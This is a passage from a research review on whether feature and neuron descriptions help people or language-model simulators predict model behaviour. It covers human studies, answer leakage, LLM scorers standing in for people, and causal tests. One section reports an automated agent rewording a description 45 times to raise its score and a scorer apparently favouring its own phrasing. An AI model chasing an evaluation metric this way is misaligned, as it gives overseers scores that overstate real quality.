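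*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) examines a language model's explanations of its own answers, which makes it the closest of these studies to how people now use AI. Hong and Roth asked 28 student volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. GPT-4 is several years old, and newer models may explain their answers better.

In the first phase, a participant saw a question, GPT-4's answer and a follow-up question, and predicted how GPT-4 would answer the follow-up. For example, GPT-4 had said that Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could not replace the pins in a bowling alley, and the participant predicted whether it would say the same if someone modified the Oscars to have the size, shape and weight of bowling pins. In the second phase, the participant also saw GPT-4's explanation of its first answer. Some explanations were reasoning that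 GPT-4 had written before answering, and others were justifications written afterwards. Each time, participants chose yes or no and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 15 more correct answers out of 700. Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38. There was no third group that saw the items twice without an explanation, so we can't tell how much of either increase came from familiarity. But the explanations clearly improved people's predictions less than people felt they had. This is worse than an unhelpful explanation that leaves readers unsure, because a confident reader has less reason to check.

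Accuracy depended heavily on the type of follow-up. When it only made a quantity or claim stronger or weaker, people were right 82% of the time without an explanation and 84% with one. When it reversed an assumption in the original question, as in the bowling example, they were right only 36% of the time without an explanation and 40% with one, both below the 50% expected from guessing. The largest improvement, from 76% to 82%, came when the follow-up added a fact. Explanations produced almost no improvement on follow-ups written by language models.

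The participants' written reasons suggest why the explanations helped with some questions and not others. People did well when an explanation stated a rule they could apply to the follow-up question. Explanations were less useful when the follow-up changed something they hadn't mentioned, and sometimes they led people to change a correct prediction. One participant read that GPT-4 had compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and took this to mean that GPT-4 would also call police work dangerous.

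Language models given the same task seemed to benefit far more, with average gains of about 30 percentage points for a weaker judge (GPT-3.5 Turbo) and 15 for a stronger one (GPT-4.1). But the models could decline to guess, which Hong and Roth counted as a wrong answer. In one typical condition, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 66% to 81%, mostly because it declined less often. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose only from 86% to 88%.

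### Keeping the answer out of the explanation

These studies all follow the rule that an explanation people can see while predicting must not reveal the answer, though they apply it in different ways. LIME's display, for example, includes the model's predicted probability, so anyone who sees a LIME explanation of the test input can read off the answer.

Hase and Bansal list three earlier studies that tested people on the same inputs they explained. In their own forward test, they explained one set of inputs and tested people on another. In their counterfactual test, they explained the original input, for which participants already knew the model's prediction. Colin and colleagues removed the maps before testing. Arora and colleagues showed explanations only after people had guessed, and not at all in the test rounds.

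Hong and Roth's design offers less protection because participants could read the explanation while they predicted the follow-up, and a fact in it sometimes answered the follow-up directly. If GPT-4 has written that a television network is Brazilian, a participant can easily guess how it will answer when asked whether the network's presenters speak Portuguese. That might be a real benefit of the explanation, since the participant has learned something GPT-4 "believes". But the prediction follows almost directly from what the model has just said, and it doesn't show that the participant could predict answers on another subject.

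A written concept can leak the answer in a similar way. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026), language models acting as readers scored highest when the "concepts" were just the names of the hidden categories.

Feature descriptions can give away the answer, depending on what people see with the new input. Suppose a study asks people to predict whether a language model will refuse a request, and one feature is described as "active when the model is about to refuse". People who learn the description beforehand and then see only the new request have to judge for themselves whether the feature will activate. If they also see that the feature is active on that request, they already have the answer. To avoid this, researchers could show which features are active on the practice requests and hide this during the test, or show it for an original request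 and ask about an altered one.

A description may still mention the model's output. For example, "makes the model more likely to apologise" is a general rule that could be false on a new input, and readers need such rules to predict anything. A description leaks the answer only when it includes information taken from the model's response to the test input.

### What carries over to feature descriptions

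The results give little reason to expect that accurate feature descriptions will let people predict a model's output well. People given the exact weights of a logistic regression predicted its output hardly better than chance. A language model has far more parts, and its features affect the output less directly.

The largest gains came when a classifier relied on something simple and visible that people would not have expected, such as the snow behind a wolf. This suggests that descriptions might also help when a language model relies on something unexpected. For example, if a model gives worse medical advice whenever a question contains a spelling mistake, a description of the responsible feature could be very useful, provided it also mentioned the effect on the advice. Descriptions have less to add on ordinary questions, because people can already guess much of what a model will say.

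Readers seem to need some information about the direction of a feature's effect on the output. Kerrigan and colleagues' tool, SAEfarer, provides this by showing how often the news classifier predicts each topic when a given feature is active. One feature fires on sports statistics, and the classifier assigns a high probability of sport to articles that activate it. This is only a correlation, since the article's other words also point to sport, but with it a reader at least knows which output to expect.

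The numbers from classifiers don't carry over to language models. A participant has a 50% chance of guessing which of two categories a classifier will choose, but a language model can write almost anything. Researchers would have to ask about one property of its response, such as whether it refuses, or have people choose between two possible continuations. If the researchers wrote the alternative continuation badly, people could spot the real one from its style.

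### The missing study

No published study appears to have given people written descriptions of SAE features and asked them to predict a language model's output. This is the main gap in the human evidence, because feature descriptions are supposed to help people both understand and anticipate what language models do.

*Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) comes closest to testing whether people can predict a whole model's output from explanations. Its 32 participants read text a language model had written and judged whether it came from early or late in training. They used hypotheses about how the text had changed, some drawn from SAE features and others written directly by a language model. Most of the SAE hypotheses improved people's judgements, but only one of the others did. However, participants sorted existing text and never had to predict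 what the model would write. The results also varied a great deal, and there were only 277 answers across 18 hypotheses, or about 15 per hypothesis.

Other user studies have tested tools for exploring features. Kerrigan and colleagues gave five PhD students 30 minutes with SAEfarer and asked for feedback, but did not measure whether the students could predict the classifier's output. Some students struggled to reproduce some features' behaviour with test cases, and the researchers concluded that users need better ways to check their understanding of a feature. Li, Wen and Jiang (2025) also ran a user study of their tool, ConceptViz, which helps researchers search for features by concept and check them against the model's behaviour.

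Researchers have mostly given this kind of prediction task to language models rather than people. CRAFT used it to test concept-based explanations of images with people. More than two years later, *ConSim* (2025), which gave the task to language models, reported finding no earlier work that had tested such explanations by prediction. That claim suggests how little human evidence there is, especially for text.

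Most of the materials for a human study already exist. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) includes tests in which the researchers hold a feature at a chosen strength and let the model continue a prompt for up to 25 tokens. In a counterfactual test of one feature, people could read the feature's description, a prompt and the model's normal continuation, then predict which of two other continuations the model wrote with the feature turned up. In a forward test, they would study a set of feature descriptions and then predict, for example, which new requests the model refuses.

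Both versions would need a group with no descriptions and a group that studied only examples of the model's inputs and outputs. Another group should get descriptions of the wrong features, for the same reason Colin and colleagues included maps unrelated to their classifier. The researchers should also choose test items so that people can't do well by giving the most obvious answer.

The study would have to be fairly large. Suppose people are right 60% of the time without descriptions and 65% with them, a larger gain than Hong and Roth found. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 1,470 independent answers in each group. Answers from the same person are not fully independent, so the real number would be higher. Online studies can collect that many answers. Zimmermann and colleagues collected over 130,000 about units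 in image networks. But the number needed is many times more than anyone has collected about SAE features and the text a language model produces.

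## Letting models stand in for human subjects

A language model can make thousands of predictions for a few dollars. *ConSim*, which tests explanations of text classifiers, used GPT-4o-mini as the reader in 24,560 experimental settings for about $7. The study of nine image networks cost $12,000 because people gave the answers. But a model can replace people only if it uses an explanation roughly as they would, and few studies have checked whether it does.

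### Explain, simulate, correlate

Automated scoring of feature descriptions began with Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, the OpenAI study that described every neuron in GPT-2. Their procedure has three steps:

1. GPT-4 reads a few text excerpts that strongly activate a neuron, along with the activation on each token, and writes a short description.
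2. GPT-4 then acts as the simulator. It sees the description and some new excerpts without their activations, and predicts the activation on each token as a whole number from 0 to 10.
3. A program correlates these predictions with the recorded activations. The correlation is the description's score.

Oikarinen and Weng report that the explainer received five excerpts and the simulator five to ten. The score is a correlation, which doesn't depend on scale, so the simulator only has to get the pattern right. If the real activations on three tokens are 0, 1 and 2, predictions of 0, 5 and 10 get a perfect score.

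*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports that about 1,000 neurons, or 0.33%, had descriptions that scored at least 0.8. A low score is even more ambiguous than a low rating, because the simulator may also have misapplied a good description.

Bills and colleagues had a stricter test, which they called ablation scoring. It replaces the neuron's real activations with the simulator's predictions while the network runs:

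ablation score = 1 − D(simulated) / D(average)

D(simulated) is how much the network's next-token predictions change when simulated activations replace the neuron's real ones, and D(average) is how much they change when the neuron's average activation is used instead. A score of 1 means the simulated activations work as well as the real ones, and a score of 0 means they work no better than the average. This test takes a lot of compute, so the researchers mostly used correlation, which they found to be a reasonable proxy.

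Neither score involves people, so Bills and colleagues also hired contractors to judge the descriptions. One worry was that GPT-4's descriptions might be a private code that helped GPT-4 predict activations but meant nothing to human readers. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024), a set of class notes on the study, reports that people preferred the higher-scoring descriptions. This is reasonable evidence against a private code. It is weaker evidence that people could predict activations from the descriptions, because people can rate a description highly without being able to use it for prediction.

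Larger simulators did better than smaller ones but still did worse than people, and OpenAI reported that GPT-4 also wrote worse descriptions than people did. Current models may well have caught up.

Researchers still use the same procedure for image networks. *LINE* (2026) scores its descriptions by having SigLIP, an image–text model, simulate the activations. For language models, many researchers now use simpler yes-or-no questions. In a detection test, the scorer decides whether a passage activates the feature. In a fuzzing test, the scorer decides whether the highlighted tokens do. People can answer these questions too, so researchers can compare their answers with a model's.

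### When people and the model agree

Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, made such a comparison for mixture-of-experts models. Each layer of these models has several subnetworks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. In gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, each layer has 32 experts and each token goes to four. The unit being explained is the router's choice of an expert, which SAE features help to explain.

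Claude Sonnet 5 described which tokens go to each subnetwork. GPT-5.6 Luna then read the description and 100 passages with some tokens highlighted, and judged for each passage whether any highlighted token fitted the description. In 15 of the passages, the highlighted tokens had gone to that subnetwork. The other 85 contained no tokens that had gone to it, and their highlights were random.

To check the scorer, two people did the same task on 150 passages, six for each of 25 subnetworks.

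| Comparison | Same answer | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| One person and the other | 80.7% | 0.487 |
| A person and the model | 85.7% | 0.602 |

Kappa removes the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement, calculated from these figures, is about 62% for the two people and 64% for a person and the model. Two readers who each said "no" to three quarters of the passages would agree about that often by luck. The kappas are uncertain by about 0.15 either way, so the model did not agree with people significantly more than the two people agreed with each other. Lasy and colleagues conclude that the scorer is a practical and reliable proxy for human judgement.

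Readers can agree with each other and all be wrong about the network, so that conclusion goes too far. Suppose two people and a language model each apply the description "the word stop" without error to the 1,000 passages in the earlier example. They will agree on every passage, giving each pair a kappa of 1, but three quarters of their "yes" answers will be wrong about the network.

GPT-5.6 Luna was often wrong about the routing. Across the layers of gpt-oss-20b, its precision averaged 47% and its recall 64%. With 15 positive passages in every 100, this works out to an accuracy of roughly 84%, about the same as always answering "no".

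Lasy and colleagues do not report how often the people were right, and we can't work it out from how often they agreed with the model. If the model was right on 84% of the 150 passages, people who agreed with it on 85.7% could have been right on anywhere from 70% to 98%. If the people were as accurate as the model, they and the model would have been wrong together on about 9% of the passages. The researchers could measure the people's accuracy by comparing their answers with the recorded routing.

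The result also depends on the scorer's instructions, so a model that agrees with people under one prompt may not agree with them under another. GPT-5.6 Luna's prompt warned against false positives. Another team had tested its own method with a more lenient prompt and equal numbers of positive and negative passages, and reported F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) above 0.8 for most subnetworks. The same method averaged 0.38 on gpt-oss-20b in Lasy and colleagues' test. Part of the difference comes from the mix of passages, since always answering "yes" gives an F1 of 0.67 when half the passages are positive but only 0.26 when 15% are.

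### Finding the intruder

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, did check people's answers against the network, but their test uses no descriptions. Each question shows five passages of 32 tokens. Four activate the same SAE feature to a similar degree, and the fifth, the intruder, does not activate it. The activating tokens are highlighted, and so are some random tokens in the intruder. The reader has to pick the intruder, and guessing would be right 20% of the time.

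The researchers answered the questions themselves for 56 features of SmolLM2, a small language model. They were right 65% of the time on average, and 78% of the time when the activating passages came from the top of the feature's range. They scored above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on one in seven.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet took the same test. Features that were easy for people were mostly easy for Claude too, and their scores had a rank correlation of 0.85. People usually scored higher, which is reassuring because a model that relied on patterns people cannot see would probably have outscored them.

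The true match may be closer, because noise in people's scores lowers the correlation. People answered only 10 to 20 questions per feature, so their score on any one feature is typically uncertain by more than 10 percentage points.

The scores of four of the five models tested also correlated more strongly with each other (0.85 to 0.91) than with the human scores (0.77 to 0.84). Noise may account for some of this difference, since each model answered 100 questions per feature. But if models share tendencies that people don't have, checking one model against another will not reveal them. The fifth model, Llama 3.1 8B, was right only 27% of the time and had the lowest correlation with the human scores, at 0.64.

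This is better evidence for using a model in place of human subjects than the agreement in *RouterInterp*, but it is about a different question. It suggests that a capable model can tell which features people will recognise from examples. Such a model could still misjudge which of two descriptions would help a person more. The human readers were also specialists in SAE features, and other people might find different features easy to recognise.

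### Replacing the reader with a similarity measure

Some substitutes do not read at all. Klindt and colleagues automated the two-image task with a program that compares each test image x with the nine reference images x₁ to x₉ and chooses the test image with the higher value of

max sim(x, xₖ), for k = 1 to 9

The function sim measures how similar two images are by comparing the activations they produce in a separate image network. The program chooses the image most similar to any single reference.

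Klindt and colleagues tested the program on data from Zimmermann and colleagues, in which 30 people judged each unit. They compared its choices with the images people picked, whether or not those choices were correct. Agreement peaked at 0.71 in the early layers of a ResNet-50 and was lower in later layers, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The program's accuracy on the task was often close to the maximum, so it varied too little between units to show which ones people find hard.

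Paulo and Belrose tried something similar with text. A small model turned each passage into a list of numbers, and a program checked whether new passages were closer to the activating examples or to the others. The resulting scores correlated at only 0.48 with people's accuracy at finding intruders, compared with 0.84 for Claude. They suspect that the small model gave too little weight to the highlighted tokens. In the "stop" example, such a model would detect that two passages are about driving but might miss the word "don't".

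Earlier attempts to do without people also had mixed results. *A psychophysics approach for quantitative comparison of interpretable computer vision models* (2019) found that experiments with people ranked explanation methods clearly, while automated measures gave unstable rankings that did not match the human ones. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) had more success by training a program to do the participant's task with each kind of explanation. The program did better with explanations that helped people than with those that did not. The study was right to test whether the same explanations help both. However, a program trained on a task may learn to use an explanation that would baffle a person at first sight.

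### Why experts' descriptions scored lower

A model scorer can also rank descriptions in an order that is hard to believe. In a project that began in autumn 2025, Parkhamchuk and Payne compared three sources of descriptions for 27 SAE features of Google's Gemma 2. The first was Delphi, EleutherAI's software for describing and scoring features. The second was an agent that could test hypotheses on the network and revise its description. The third was a group of human interpretability researchers, who could also try prompts and turn a feature up or down. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the automated descriptions and did the yes-or-no scoring for all three sources.

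| Source | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% |
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% |

Parkhamchuk and Payne's summary gives the experts' score as 58%, compared with 82% for the agent and 84% for Delphi. This overstates the gap, because 58% is the experts' score on the detection test alone, while the other two figures are averages of all three tests. The experts' average was 67.6%, which is still well behind, and they had the best description for only one of the 27 features.

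Several details suggest that the scorer was a large part of the problem. The experts may also have explained the features badly. They wrote their descriptions to cover weak activations and unusual cases, and may have added wrong or unnecessary conditions.

For a feature that fires on "so far", Delphi's description was "The phrase 'so far'", which scored 97.5% on detection. The experts' description also covered "thus far" and "to date", and scored 59%. Anyone who applied the experts' description correctly would say "yes" to the same passages as a reader of Delphi's, plus the few that contain the other two phrases. Those few passages can hardly account for a 38-point difference, so Claude Haiku 4.5 must have misapplied the experts' description. The model may have said "yes" to many passages that merely contained "to", because the description includes "to date".

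The experts and Delphi also differed most, by about 20 points, on features that fire mostly on a single token. Those should be the easiest to describe, so it seems unlikely that the experts did so badly on them.

The embedding test supports the same conclusion. It measures whether a description is closer to activating passages than to others, without asking Claude for a judgement. The experts were only 1.6 points behind on this test, but this is weak evidence because the measure may be too crude to separate good descriptions from bad ones.

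For another feature, the experts wrote that it anticipates a next token related to applications. Their description scored 55% on detection, while Delphi's description of the feature's inputs scored 85.5%. Detection tests only whether the reader can recognise activating inputs, so the experts got no credit for describing the feature's effect.

The agent also had the advantage of seeing its scores while it worked. In one run it reworded a description 45 times, trying to improve its score by 2%. A simple script that tried several styles of description and kept the highest-scoring one beat both the agent and Delphi. Delphi writes each description once, so revising against the scores doesn't explain its lead over the experts. But the same model wrote and scored Delphi's descriptions, and its own phrasing may be easier for it to apply.

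Delphi's descriptions could also be poor despite high scores. When Parkhamchuk and Payne checked the first 50 features by hand, they rejected 19 of its descriptions. Seven covered the wrong range of inputs, seven missed that the feature was mainly about the output, two were factually wrong and three were hard to read.

The agent and Delphi scored similarly, and the experts failed to beat them. Parkhamchuk and Payne take this as weak evidence that the SAE features themselves limit how well any description can score. The experts' results don't support this if the scorer misread their descriptions. A better test would have human readers do the detection task with both sets of descriptions. Researchers could also have a model reword the experts' descriptions without changing their content. A sharp rise in scores would mean that the original wording had lowered them.

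Other comparisons had different results. In OpenAI's study, people wrote better descriptions than GPT-4, while EleutherAI found that descriptions by models and people were similar. Atkinson and Feucht report that, for artificial neurons whose correct descriptions were known, human judges slightly preferred descriptions written by the agent MAIA to those written by people.

### Solving the task without the explanation

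A model asked to predict another model's output may not need the explanation. *ConSim* and its re-examination by Poché and colleagues show how this happens with text classifiers, such as one that predicts a person's profession from a short biography.

In *ConSim*, the simulator first reads about the task and the concepts that matter to the classifier, each described in a few words. In some versions it also sees example texts with the classifier's predictions. It then predicts the classifier's output on new texts without any explanation of those texts. *ConSim* compares several ways of extracting concepts, including SAEs and the kind of non-negative factorisation that CRAFT uses. Factorisation ranked first with all three simulators, GPT-4o-mini and two versions of Gemini 1.5, and the rest of the ranking was similar across them.

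When GPT-4o-mini, the simulator, could see the real class names, such as "surgeon", its predictions were no better with explanations than without them. The researchers suspected that it was ignoring the concepts and classifying the texts itself. They replaced the names with labels such as "Class_0", and the explanations then clearly improved its predictions. They acknowledge that there is no proof that people would rank the methods the same way.

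Poché and colleagues repeated the experiments in 2026 with newer simulators and more kinds of explanation. Like Hase and Bansal, they chose texts so that the classifier was wrong on half of them. A simulator that classified every text correctly would match the classifier only 50% of the time. Yet on several datasets, simulators that saw only the task and the class names, without any explanations or classifier predictions, matched it more than 70% of the time. At least 20 of those 70 percentage points must come from texts the classifier got wrong, so the simulators made at least 40% (20/50) of the same mistakes.

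Explanations helped simulators little when the classes had their real names. For one group of medical professions, one method explained "dentist" with words such as "Scholarship" and "Professor", which counted against that class. An SAE gave "Dentistry" and "teeth". Simulators averaged 71.2% accuracy on that group with either method's concepts. Telling a simulator explicitly to imitate the classifier generally made its predictions worse.

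Explanations helped most on hard tasks, such as distinguishing easily confused emotions like anger and annoyance. This fits the idea that simulators rely on their own knowledge when they can. Poché and colleagues caution that small gains don't prove that the simulators ignored the explanations, which may have contained little useful information.

Hiding the class names creates another problem, because an explanation can reveal them. If it links "Class_0" to the concept "surgeon", the simulator can infer what the label means and go back to classifying biographies itself. This is why the class names beat every real method when Poché and colleagues used them as concepts, even though they reveal nothing about how the classifier works. Removing the names from the explanations would not be enough, because a concept such as "performs operations" also identifies the class.

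These experiments used simulators with at most 15 billion parameters and no step-by-step reasoning, so the strongest current models might make better use of explanations. They might also be better than those simulators at classifying the texts without explanations.

The re-examination also weakens the argument that a ranking is sound because several simulators agree on it. Three of the simulators gave the same answer about 85% of the time, as expected if they all rely on similar knowledge of the task.

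### Which faults people share

People take the same shortcut when they can, as the no-explanation baselines in earlier sections show. Replacing the simulator with a person would not fix a test that readers can pass without the explanation.

A person would also benefit from a leaked label, and might even take the leak as a sign of quality. Hase and colleagues collected 902 human ratings and found that explanations tended to be rated higher when they gave away the answer. Their own measure, which adjusts for leakage, had little relation to the ratings.

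People can also agree on a description that is wrong about the network, and some would misapply a long one, especially in a hurry. But they would probably make different mistakes from Claude Haiku 4.5. For example, few people given a description about "to date" would say "yes" to every passage with the word "to".

Other faults are more specific to models. If one copy of GPT-4 writes a description and another reads it, the second could rely on a private code that a person cannot decode, or on its familiarity with the first copy's phrasing. A model also has far broader knowledge than most participants. It could apply "fires on Finnish case endings" correctly, while a reader who knows no Finnish could not. The model's score would then fairly measure the description's accuracy but overstate how useful the description is to most people.

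### What a model must match

To show that a model can replace people, researchers should give both the same inputs and descriptions, and compare their answers with what the network does. Some people and some runs of the model should get no description.

The model should rank descriptions in the same order as people. The test needs several descriptions of each unit, including some that are too broad, some that are too narrow and some that belong to a different unit. Paulo and Belrose compared rankings of features, which is not enough. If a model ranks Delphi's descriptions higher but people predict better with the experts' descriptions, researchers who relied on the model would choose the wrong ones.

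It should also make the same errors. Overall agreement is a poor guide to this, because two accurate readers will often agree simply by both being right. If a person is right with probability a and the model with probability b, and their errors are unrelated, they will agree on a yes-or-no question with probability

ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

If a model and a person each get 80% of yes-or-no predictions right and their errors are independent, they should agree on 68% of inputs. Agreement well above that level means they tend to fail on the same inputs. Whether they do matters when researchers use the model's scores to improve descriptions. If the model often misinterprets negation and people don't, selecting for high scores could remove the word "don't" from a description that people would have understood.

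Finally, the description should improve the model's accuracy about as much as it improves people's. In Hong and Roth's study, the measured gain was many times larger for the model judges than for people, partly because the models could decline to guess.

A researcher who only wants to pick the better of two descriptions needs a model that ranks them as people would. A researcher who wants to claim that people can predict a feature's behavior from its description also needs to know how much the description helps them. In either case, checking the model against people validates it only for the instructions and kind of description tested, and the result doesn't carry over to other models.

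Lasy and colleagues could first use their existing data to compare their two readers' 300 answers with the recorded routing. They could then show people the same passages without the descriptions. Those people might do better than chance, because the highlighted tokens may have something visible in common in the positive passages but are random in the negative ones.

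## Causal and coverage tests: what accurate prediction can miss

A test of predicted activations covers only the inputs the researchers chose. It also leaves the network running as normal, so it can't show how a unit affects the output. Researchers can examine both problems without human subjects by searching for inputs where a description fails and by changing a unit's activation to see how the model's text changes.

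### Errors in GPT-4's best-rated descriptions

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, ran both kinds of test on GPT-2 neuron descriptions that GPT-4 had written for OpenAI. They counted about 1,700 neurons, the top 0.6%, whose descriptions scored at least 0.8 on OpenAI's automated measure, and tested a random 300 of them.

The researchers built two sets of sentences for each neuron. For one set, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the description and write a sentence around each. For the other, they searched a large body of text for words that activate the neuron and used GPT-3.5 to check whether those words fit the description.

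Precision averaged 0.64 and recall 0.50. Even among the best-rated descriptions, about a third of the phrases that fit the description did not activate the neuron, and half of the phrases that activated the neuron did not fit the description. The recall figure is less reliable because it depends on how many sentences came from each set, and because the researchers counted any activation above zero.

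OpenAI's scores were no guide to which descriptions had these errors. Their correlation with F1 was −0.1, though all the scores lay between 0.8 and 1, which left little variation to correlate. The mix of top and random excerpts in OpenAI's scoring rarely exposes a description that is too broad, and Huang and colleagues show how rarely. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000", and its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". If a share n of all excerpts contains "2001", the chance that at least one of OpenAI's five random excerpts does is

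1 − (1 − n)⁵ ≈ 5n

If one excerpt in 10,000 mentions 2001, that chance is 0.05%. The description would almost certainly get a perfect score, although half the years it names don't activate the neuron.

Some of the faulty descriptions are nearly right. One neuron, described as responding to "small or minor changes", fired about as strongly on "major", "drastic" and "enormous". At least six of the 100 descriptions that the researchers inspected by hand missed an opposite in this way. Another neuron, described as responding to "days of the week", also fired on "Google" and "Facebook" after the word "on", and tended not to fire on days of the week that didn't follow "on". In most cases, though, the extra activating words had nothing to do with the description, which suggests that the neuron responds to several unrelated things.

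A human prediction test would catch these errors if it included the right inputs. Someone who has read the description "small or minor changes" will wrongly predict that the neuron does not activate on "a major turning point", and comparing the prediction with the recorded activation will reveal the error. But nobody working only from the description "days of the week" would think to test "Google". To find such inputs, researchers have to start from the neuron's activations, including the weaker ones.

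A study with human readers would also reveal ambiguity in the descriptions, because readers would disagree about what they cover. More than 30% of GPT-4's descriptions contain the phrase "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items", which might cover all Italian food or only pizza ingredients. Huang and colleagues dropped ambiguous sentences from their test sets, which probably made the descriptions look better.

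### Features that stay silent on matching text

A feature can fail to activate on a passage that looks just like its activating examples. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured how often this happens. For each SAE feature, they showed GPT-4.1-mini fifteen short activating passages and had it write ten similar ones. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new passages that activate it. In this report's terms, sensitivity is the precision that an ideal description of the examples would have.

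The model received no description of the feature. In early trials, adding an automated description made the new passages less likely to activate the feature, and the researchers suspect that some descriptions were too general.

In an SAE with about a million features, 1,347 of those tested scored at least 0.9 for interpretability on an automated measure. Most of these activated on more than half of the new passages, but 82 (6%) did not, and 23 (under 2%) activated on at most a fifth. Average sensitivity was lower in larger SAEs, falling from 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 with a million.

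These figures exclude features that activated too rarely to supply 15 examples and features that often stopped activating when the examples were shortened. In the largest SAEs, this removed about four fifths of the features. Those that remained may be simpler than average.

A low score could also mean that GPT-4.1-mini wrote poor imitations, so Tian and colleagues ran a blinded human evaluation of 102 passages. Raters saw several activating examples and one new passage, and judged how closely the new one resembled the examples. They rated 79% of the generated passages that failed to activate the feature "indistinguishable" from the examples, compared with 83% of passages that did activate it. They rated all the passages written for a different feature as weakly related or unrelated. The samples were small (62 failed passages, 24 activating ones and 16 for other features), and at least one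 author helped with the rating. Still, the raters could hardly have told the activating passages from the failed ones.

If researchers added such passages to a prediction task, readers would expect the feature to fire and would often be wrong. The task would reveal the problem but not its cause. One known cause is absorption, in which a general feature doesn't fire because a more specific one fires instead. For example, a mathematics feature might not fire on algebra. Readers could then predict it correctly from the description "mathematics except algebra". But if no one can put into words which passages the feature misses, a better description won't help.

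*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* reports some features that activate on a very large share of all text, and others that activate disproportionately on the marker at the start of every text. Their descriptions mention neither behavior. Including random passages in a human test would reveal the first kind, but the second is harder to catch because people don't normally see the marker.

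### Swapping a neuron's activation

In their other test, Huang and colleagues asked whether GPT-2 uses a neuron in the way its description suggests. Take a neuron described as responding to years. The researchers give the model the prompt "The year after 2000 is" and record the neuron's activation. They then run "The year after 2023 is", but replace the neuron's activation with the recorded one. If the neuron carries the year, the model should now answer 2001 instead of 2024. In general, for a prompt b and another prompt s,

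output on b, with the neuron's activation taken from s = output on s

The score is the share of prompt pairs for which this holds. The researchers used 256 pairs per task, all built from prompts that GPT-2 answered correctly without any change.

The researchers found no task on which swapping a single neuron reliably changed the model's answer. Because a single neuron may have little effect, they also swapped groups of neurons with similar descriptions, such as those about numbers, verbs or places. Within each group, they started with the neurons whose descriptions GPT-4 had scored highest. On most tasks, these neurons changed the output about as often as randomly chosen ones, but on numbers they did so more often.

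However, swapping every neuron of this type in the early layers had a strong effect on the model's answers. The researchers also ranked neurons higher if they fired on the relevant words in the test prompts and stayed silent on others. In the first layer, swapping only the top 20% produced 80% of the full effect.

That last result complicates the lesson usually drawn from this study, because the ranking uses only activations and still picked out neurons that affect the output. GPT-4's descriptions may therefore have failed the causal test partly because they were wrong about when the neurons activate. A better prediction test would have rejected some of them before anyone changed an activation.

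The study's findings on description quality are now mainly of historical interest, because much stronger models than GPT-4 now write the descriptions, mostly of SAE features. But testing descriptions against both inputs and outputs has become more common. *SAEExplainer* (2026), for example, scores each description on how well it identifies activating text and how well it matches what the model writes when the feature is turned up.

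*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) also found that the features that responded most selectively to a concept were not the ones whose removal changed the output most. The features affected the output in the expected direction, but each contributed only a little. At the extreme, a feature could be "selective-but-inert", meaning that it responds strongly to one concept but removing it changes nothing. A person could predict such a feature's activation perfectly from its description, but the description would still not help anyone change what the model does.

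### What activates a feature and what it does

One feature in Google's Gemma 2 activates mainly on text about business and competition. When researchers amplify the feature, the model writes about war. Together, these facts suggest that the feature helps produce phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues give this example in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, where they argue that a description should cover both the inputs that activate a feature and its effect on the output.

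They compared three ways of collecting evidence for a model to summarise:

- MaxAct uses the passages that activate the feature most.
- VocabProj calculates which tokens the feature's direction in the network favours.
- TokenChange turns the feature up on 32 random prompts and records which tokens become more or less likely.

VocabProj needs no text at all. If v is the feature's direction, it computes

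w = W_U · LayerNorm(v)

where LayerNorm rescales v and W_U is the matrix that turns the model's final internal state into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The tokens with the highest scores in w are the ones the feature most directly promotes.

To test whether a description matched a feature's effect on the output, the researchers generated one set of text with that feature turned up or down, and two more sets by doing the same with other features. A judge model read the description and chose the matching set, so guessing would be right a third of the time. On SAE features from Gemma 2's main stream of internal states, the judge was right 49% of the time with MaxAct descriptions and 57% with VocabProj. Descriptions of activating inputs were generally worse at this test but better at identifying activating text. On GPT-2's main stream, however, the two methods scored about the same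 on the output test. Combining all three kinds of evidence usually gave the best results on both tests.

Their test of inputs was lenient. A model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five on unrelated subjects, and the description passed if the first five had a higher average activation than the second five. For the feature that fires only on "don't stop" and "won't stop", the description "the word stop" would pass if just one of the first five sentences contained "don't stop".

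Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, use a stricter test. A model writes prompts that fit the description and near-miss prompts that fall just outside it. The score is

input score = 2 · A · B / (A + B)

where A is the share of fitting prompts that activate the feature and B is the share of near misses that don't. "The word stop" would lose points on A because of prompts such as "bus stop", and "stop after don't" would lose points on B because of "won't stop". People could do the same task by predicting the feature's response to each prompt.

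In two studies, a description of a feature's inputs often left out something about its effect. The 2025 researchers compared MaxAct and VocabProj descriptions by hand for 100 SAE features, using only descriptions that had passed both tests. The two descriptions were similar for 41 features. For 23, one was more general than the other, and for another 23 they covered different aspects that made sense together. The remaining 13 pairs had no clear relation. Liu and colleagues found that inputs and effects had different meanings for 70.7% of the features for which they could describe both reliably. The proportions aren't strictly comparable because the studies used different categories.

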